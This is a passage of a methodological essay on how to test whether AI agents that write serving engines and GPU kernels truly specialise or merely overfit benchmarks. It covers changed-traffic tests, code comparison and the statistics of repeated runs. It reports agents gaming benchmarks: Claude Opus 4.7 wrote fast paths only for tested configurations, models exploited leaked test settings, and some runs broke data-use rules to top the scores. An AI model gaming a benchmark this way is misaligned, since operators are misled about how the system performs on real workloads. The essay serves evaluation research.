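*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) defends specialising GPU kernels to the sizes of their inputs. Programmers use known sizes to decide how to divide the work among threads, how much fast memory to reserve and how to load data. The paper argues that testing such a kernel on other sizes would measure robustness to change instead of the quality of the optimisation.

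Both positions make sense for serving engines if we separate what stays fixed from what varies. The dimensions of a model's weights never change after training, so a kernel can safely depend on them. The number of requests in a batch changes with demand, so a server that works only with batches of 20 is fragile. A shared prompt of exactly 32,768 tokens could be either, because the operator might use the same document all year, or the benchmark's designers might just have picked a round number.

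*KernelBench-Verified* rejects some uses of the input data. Its example is a kernel that returns its input unchanged because all the test values happen to be positive, which gives wrong answers on other valid inputs. The code-editing server also exploits what its inputs usually look like, but the full model checks every predicted token, so an unusual request is processed more slowly but still correctly.

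Tests on changed traffic need their own accuracy check. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) explains that a kernel can pass at the one size a benchmark uses and fail at others, for example because it mishandles the elements left over when a size doesn't divide evenly into blocks. Kamahori and colleagues report image quality under changed conditions, but for the other systems they report only speed, plus the number of completed requests for the shared-prefix server.

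A contract can settle in advance which changes to the workload are fair. The one in Bespoke OLAP, the database study, lists the queries that the engine must handle. Failing on a listed query counts as an error, and any other query goes to a general engine. Wehrstein and colleagues tested on several smaller versions of the data so that the agent couldn't hard-code row numbers or counts.

As the amount of data grew, the system's lead over DuckDB stayed steady on the TPC-H benchmark and increased on the film data. Operators would want this because data grows over time in most companies. The system still depends on the listed queries, but not on the amount of data used in the test.

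A contract for the shared-prefix server might require it to handle between one and 40 simultaneous requests with the same 32,768-token opening and answers of up to 512 tokens. The current server would fail that contract, but its central idea of saving one snapshot at the end of the shared text would still be sound. For the code-editing server, a contract could cover one request at a time with a prediction attached, and the server could send everything else to vLLM. That fallback would take more resources than it does for a database, because Qwen3-32B's weights take about 64 GB at two bytes each, and a second copy wouldn't fit on the same 80 GB H100. Adding another form of speculative decoding to the agents' server might take fewer resources.

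### How often agents' gains disappear on new inputs

The most detailed evidence comes from GPU kernels. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models improve kernels for scientific computing and cryptography on an Apple chip. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the search program kept it only if it scored higher on a few known configurations. At the end, Gallego measured the winning kernel on a configuration the search had not used.

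In 53 cases, the winner beat the starting kernel by at least 5% on the known configurations. In 16 of them (30%), this gain didn't carry over to new configurations. Gallego attributes nine of these failures to code tuned for the known configurations, two to wrong answers on new ones, and three to a strategy that suited only the original data. The other two were harmless, because the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit on the new configuration and left no room for improvement.

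In one cryptographic task, every known configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that case and left a slow one for all others. Its kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original in the search, but only 0.90 times as fast on the final test, which used degree 3 and a different number system. Nobody had asked the model to exploit the benchmark, but the search rewarded only speed on degree 2.

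Reading the code can reveal a fast path like this one, but other failures are harder to see. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine that the compiler copies into the kernel three times in the tested mode and 15 times in an untested mode. The larger version ran out of the GPU's fastest storage. The speedup was 2.10 in the tested mode but fell to 0.34, a slowdown, in the untested one, although the new code contained no condition that mentioned either mode.

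Gallego's 30% figure leaves out some large losses. One kernel sorted values into groups, and its speedup fell from 8.36× to 1.18× when most of the values belonged in a few groups instead of being spread evenly. The kernel still counts as a success because it stayed more than 5% faster than the original. Its *S* is about 2.0, as large as for the code-editing server without a prediction. This is a good reason to report the whole profile instead of a pass rate.

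Gallego ran only one search for each model and task, on a single type of chip, so the exact rates are uncertain. The tasks are also much smaller than a serving engine. The results still show how a search can produce narrow code without anyone intending it. VibeServe also keeps or rejects versions according to a fixed benchmark.

### Choosing the changes

Kamahori and colleagues chose their changes by hand. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had AI agents search for valid workloads on which an AI-improved program does worse than the human-written original. The search covered 30 programs for tasks such as scheduling database transactions and placing models on GPUs, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases the AI-improved program ran much more slowly, in 11 it used much more memory, in seven it crashed or returned an invalid result, and in six it gave a worse solution.

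One original program had 45 lines and placed each model on the least loaded GPU. Its AI-written replacement had 456 lines and compared many arrangements. The replacement scored better on the benchmark, but its running time grew much faster with the number of GPUs. An operator who needs quick decisions on a large cluster might prefer the original.

A search like this finds failures that researchers might not think to test. But it looks only for workloads where the new program is worse, and any specialised system will have some, so someone still has to judge whether each one could occur in practice. When Zhou and colleagues penalised candidates for their weaknesses during development, the selected programs avoided those weaknesses, but their benchmark gains shrank. Some ended up close to the human-written version. So at least part of the original gain had come at the expense of other workloads,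 though some of that loss may have been acceptable to an operator who never runs those workloads.

The agents also shouldn't be able to guess the changes in advance. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally included the final test configuration, and models wrote special code for it. When he removed this information and ran the tasks again, four such special cases disappeared. In one task, the speedup on the final test fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Agents may still guess a secret configuration if it comes from a short list of common values. Models often guess powers of two, so Gallego recommends other sizes. For the shared-prefix server, a prompt of 21,700 tokens and a batch of 13 requests would be harder to guess than 16,384 tokens and eight requests.

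Testing on new samples of the same workload is a narrower check than changing the workload. The final test in *ServerBench* uses sessions that the agents didn't see during development, but they come from the same collection as the development sessions. This can catch a server that relies on particular sessions, or one that an agent tuned on an unusually light sample, but not one that would perform poorly with a different kind of user. VibeServe's large AMD comparison has the same limit, because its final measurement uses a held-out fifth of the same workload.

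The length of the test should stay the same too. *ServerBench* replayed finished servers for different lengths of time, with the same sessions and load. On average, the servers scored 1.42 to 1.70 times as high in five-minute tests as in half-hour ones, depending on the task. A researcher who changed the workload and shortened the test could mistake this effect for a change in how well the server suits its traffic.

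## How should the tests be combined, and how many runs are needed?

No single test can identify the source of a good score. The table shows the result we would expect from each test under each of five explanations.

| Source of the score | Parameter search on the reference | Changed starting point | Code comparison | Changed workload evidence | Changed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine run as it is | Search matches or beats it | Score falls if the agent has no engine to run | Near-total match | Same submission | Level with the engine's defaults |
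| Engine with tuned settings | Search roughly matches it | Score falls if the agent has no engine to run | Near-total match, different options | Settings may change, code stays the same | Level with an engine tuned the same way |
| Same design rewritten | Search matches or beats it | Similar score from either start | Low match | Same design | Roughly level with the engine |
| Design adapted to the workload | Submission can beat search | Similar idea from either start, if the agent can build it | Low match from scratch, high if seeded | Design changes with the evidence | Lead shrinks when the exploited feature goes |
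| Overfitting to the benchmark | Submission can beat search | Can happen from either start | Low or high | Design follows chance details of the sample | Lead collapses, or the server crashes, after small changes |

Parameter search can't distinguish an untouched engine from a rewrite of its design, or useful adaptation from overfitting. Code comparison can't distinguish a rewrite from an original design, because both match the engine's code poorly. Changing the starting point has the same weakness, since an agent can rewrite, adapt or overfit without the engine's files. Changing the evidence or the traffic can't distinguish an untouched engine from a rewrite, because both stay the same when the evidence changes and perform like the engine when the traffic changes.

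Code comparison and changed traffic together separate most of the rows, and the launch options separate the first two. Only new agent runs can show whether the workload caused a design choice, or whether the agent could have done as well by editing the engine.

One system can also belong in two rows of the table, so it is better to apply the table to each important component than to the whole system. For example, VibeServe's shared-prefix server saves its snapshot in a place that suits the workload, but it waits forever for a twentieth request.

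### From cheap tests to expensive ones

It makes sense to start by checking which code runs. A launch script may call an engine through a wrapper that obscures it, and an installed engine may go unused, as vLLM did in the seeded speech run. The list of running processes, the loaded libraries and a profile of GPU time show which code is in use, and checking them takes minutes. Comparing the code is just as quick. If the server is an unmodified engine, only its settings remain to be explained.

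The next step is a parameter search on the reference, with its default settings among the candidates. *InferenceBench* assumes an H100 costs $1.99 an hour, so a two-hour search costs about $4 for one engine and about $12 for three. Trying more engines is a better use of money than trying more search methods, because the three methods gave similar results on any one engine.

If the submission still outperforms the tuned reference, researchers can freeze the submission and change the traffic. Testing both systems under ten conditions, at half an hour per run, takes ten machine-hours. Some conditions should remove the feature the submission seems to exploit, and others should change only incidental details.

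Paired agent runs come last. Changing the workload evidence usually takes less time than comparing starting points, because both arms can restart from a saved project and run for only a couple of hours. Comparing starting points requires a complete development run in each arm.

### How much do identical runs differ?

Chance matters most in these last tests, because the same agent can build quite different systems from the same instructions. Kamahori and colleagues ran VibeServe three times with identical settings on each of three tasks. The table gives the speedups over each task's baseline.

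| Task | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 4.78 | 6.66 | 5.62 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Speech recognition | 2.45 | 4.59 | 3.31 | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| JSON on a MacBook | 2.08 | 2.30 | 2.21 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The best speech run was 1.87 times as fast as the worst. If one had started from vLLM and the other from an empty repository, the difference would have looked like a large effect of the starting point.

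The last column uses natural logarithms because speedups multiply, and on a log scale doubling and halving a speed are changes of equal size. A log standard deviation of 0.17 means about two-thirds of runs should fall within a factor of 1.19 of the typical run.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

For two groups of independent runs, the approximate number needed in each arm is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / (ln *r*)²

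Here *s* is the standard deviation of log speed between runs in the same arm, and *r* is the true ratio between the arms' typical speeds. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so 5% of experiments would report a difference if the arms were equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so 80% of experiments would detect a true ratio of *r*. The factor of 2 accounts for variation in both arms.

VibeServe's larger AMD comparison found a ratio of 1.37, and ln 1.37 is about 0.315. With *s* = 0.17, the formula gives

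*n* = 2 × 7.85 × 0.0289 / 0.0991 ≈ 4.6

or 5 runs per arm after rounding up. With *s* = 0.30, close to the speech task's spread, it gives 14.3, or 15 runs. A t-test, which allows for having to estimate the spread from the same few runs, adds about one run per arm.

| True ratio | Runs per arm if *s* = 0.17 | Runs per arm if *s* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 24 | 73 |
| 1.37 | 5 | 15 |
| 1.69 | 2 | 6 |

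The first row is roughly the lead that would have remained in that comparison if speculative decoding had worked in the seeded run. The last row is the lead on the smaller AMD task. Halving a difference quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example from ordinary coding benchmarks, where detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36.

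The weakest part of these calculations is the assumption that the spread on one task carries over to another. The repeated runs used one GPU or a laptop and lasted five rounds or three hours, while the larger AMD runs lasted 105 hours on four chips. Longer runs might converge on similar speeds, or early differences might grow. Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of spread. Even if log speeds follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the shared-prefix task's *s* runs from about 0.09 to 1.05. A researcher should therefore treat 5 and 15 as planning figures and revise them after the first few runs on the task itself.

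### What can one run per arm show?

The published VibeServe comparisons of starting points have one seeded run each, and both AMD comparisons also have only one from-scratch run. If the two starting points were equally good, a single pair of runs would still show a gap of at least 1.37 in either direction about 19% of the time with *s* = 0.17 and 46% of the time with *s* = 0.30. A gap of at least 1.69 would appear about 3% and 22% of the time, respectively.

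The new engine won both AMD comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation than either result would alone. The logs add some support, because in both cases the seeded agents failed to get a net benefit from speculative decoding. Still, two pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect with any precision.

Testing the finished servers on thousands of requests wouldn't solve this problem. It would show more precisely which of two servers is faster, but not what the agent would build next time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a statistical test that correctly compared two observed runs but couldn't establish that the methods behind them differed.

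Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate these two kinds of variation. They studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, memories or tools. The variance of a score is τ² + σ², where τ is how much the true quality of the results differs between runs, and σ is the noise in measuring one finished result. Testing each result *m* times reduces the total to

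*s*² = τ² + σ²/*m*

The extra tests reduce only the second term, which can be large for serving systems. In *ServerBench*, results from half-hour tests of one finished server on different samples of sessions varied by about 19% of their mean, and results from five-minute tests by 37%. For example, if τ = 0.17 and σ = 0.19, detecting a 1.37-fold difference would need 11 agent runs per arm with one half-hour test each, but only 6 with five tests each. The extra tests are good value at under a dollar of GPU time each.

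Few researchers repeat the runs themselves. Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers on such methods and found that only six averaged more than one run. Their own 1,030 runs suggest that, on one coding benchmark, comparing one run per method would identify the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Even three runs may not be enough. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a flight-delay prediction task. Three-run comparisons put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken about 39 to 113 runs per arm. Those differences were small compared with the spread between runs, so detecting a 1.37-fold gap between servers may take far fewer runs.

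Getting a good server is easier than ranking the agents. Keeping the best rule-abiding result out of three attempts reliably improved what Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents delivered, but three attempts weren't enough to rank them.

### The cost of paired runs

The two runs in the larger AMD comparison cost roughly $6,000 together. Five runs per arm would cost about $30,000 and take 44 days on a single machine. Fifteen runs per arm would cost about $90,000.

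Starting with smaller tasks is cheaper. Five runs per arm would cost around $2,300 if each cost as much as VibeServe's original shared-prefix run. The five-round repeats used about a tenth as many input tokens as that original 15-round run. But stopping early can give the wrong answer. In the larger AMD comparison, the seeded run was ahead at 60 hours and behind at 105.

Showing that two starting points are equally good takes more runs than showing that one is better. A non-significant result may only mean that there were too few runs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) instead uses an equivalence test, which counts two options as equivalent only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. With *s* = 0.17, showing that seeded and from-scratch runs perform within a factor of 1.1 of each other would take about 67 runs per arm, even if their true performance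 were exactly equal.

Pairing can reduce these numbers by removing variation that both arms share. Because speeds differ between MI300A machines, Kamahori and colleagues measured individual improvements on the same machine. Using the same session samples in both arms helps similarly. But pairing can't remove the agent's randomness, which may be the larger problem.

Conclusions about agents in general also require several tasks, because ten runs on one model are weak evidence about the next. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three runs for each task and setting, takes the difference between settings within each task, and treats the tasks as the independent observations. This made several previously unclear differences statistically significant, because cost varied far more between tasks than between settings. By this standard, the two AMD comparisons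 would still count as only two observations if each were repeated ten times.

### What to hold fixed and report

Both arms should have the same access to outside help, apart from the thing under test. In a from-scratch arm with internet access, the agent can download the engine it was supposed to work without. Installed packages and guides such as VibeServe's library can also weaken the contrast between the arms. Researchers should therefore publish the exact versions of the packages, guides and engine, and name the exact agent model.

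The arms should run during the same period. On all three repeated VibeServe tasks, the original speedup (3.45 for the shared prefix, 1.69 for speech and 2.6 for JSON) fell outside the range of the three later speedups. This would happen by chance one time in eight, but the setup may also have changed between the original and later runs. Alternating between arms prevents such changes from favouring one of them.

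The baseline should get as much tuning as the submission, and hours alone are a poor measure of tuning effort. In the larger AMD comparison, both arms had equal time, but the agents on the new engine wrote 21.8 million tokens and those on SGLang wrote 5.4 million. Evaluation jobs on the shared cluster could also wait in a queue. A useful report would give the tokens, GPU time and cost for each arm, and a graph of the best result over time.

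Researchers should choose the held-out traffic and the changes to it before development starts, and hide both from the agents. They also need a rule for failed runs, since a speed of zero has no logarithm. One option is to give a failed run the speed of the tuned reference engine, because an operator could fall back on it. *ServerBench* allowed one rerun after a clearly anomalous failure and reported the strongest verified submission. This approach is reasonable for showing what an agent can achieve, but it overstates how well a typical run performs.

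Checks for broken rules should come before any comparison of averages. Ten of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

### An invented submission

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent builds a server for a company's support assistant. Every request begins with the same 6,000-token manual, the answers often quote it, and 24 requests run at once. The server produces 1,800 tokens per second, compared with 1,000 for the reference engine on its default settings.

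A profile shows that none of the reference engine's own code is running, although both servers call the same attention library. Only 3% of the agent's code matches the engine's in a code comparison. The agent's server also has an unusual feature, an index of the manual that it builds at startup and uses to guess the next words of each answer. These findings rule out the possibility that the agent ran the engine unchanged or only tuned its settings.

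A two-hour search then raises the reference engine to 1,385 tokens per second, partly by turning on its own speculative decoding. The 1.80-fold lead is now 1.30-fold. The researchers freeze both systems and change the traffic:

| Traffic | Submission | Tuned reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,800 | 1,385 | 1.30 |
| A different manual of 7,300 tokens | 1,750 | 1,370 | 1.28 |
| 17 requests at once | 1,420 | 1,110 | 1.28 |
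| Answers that never quote the manual | 1,150 | 1,190 | 0.97 |

The lead remains when incidental details change but disappears when the answers stop quoting the manual. A design adapted to the workload explains this much better than a rewrite or overfitting does.

To test whether the workload caused the choice, the researchers restart the agent 12 times from a version saved before it built the index. Six runs get real answers, and six get answers that don't quote the manual. The agent builds the index in five of the six runs with real answers and in none of the others. If the type of answer made no difference, all five runs that built the index would fall in the same group only about 1.5% of the time.

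Finally, they do five full runs seeded with the reference engine's code and five from scratch in an empty repository. The typical from-scratch server is 1.04 times as fast as the typical seeded one. With a log standard deviation of 0.17, the 95% interval for that ratio is 0.81 to 1.33, so it's unclear from these runs which starting point is better.

The verdict is that the agent specialised. It built the index because of facts about the workload, and the index probably accounts for most of the 1.30-fold lead over the tuned engine. The rest of the original 1.80-fold lead isn't evidence of new design, because the engine's options could produce it. The company has a good reason to use the server as long as its answers keep quoting the manual, but the researchers can't claim that the agent needed to write a new engine to get this speed.
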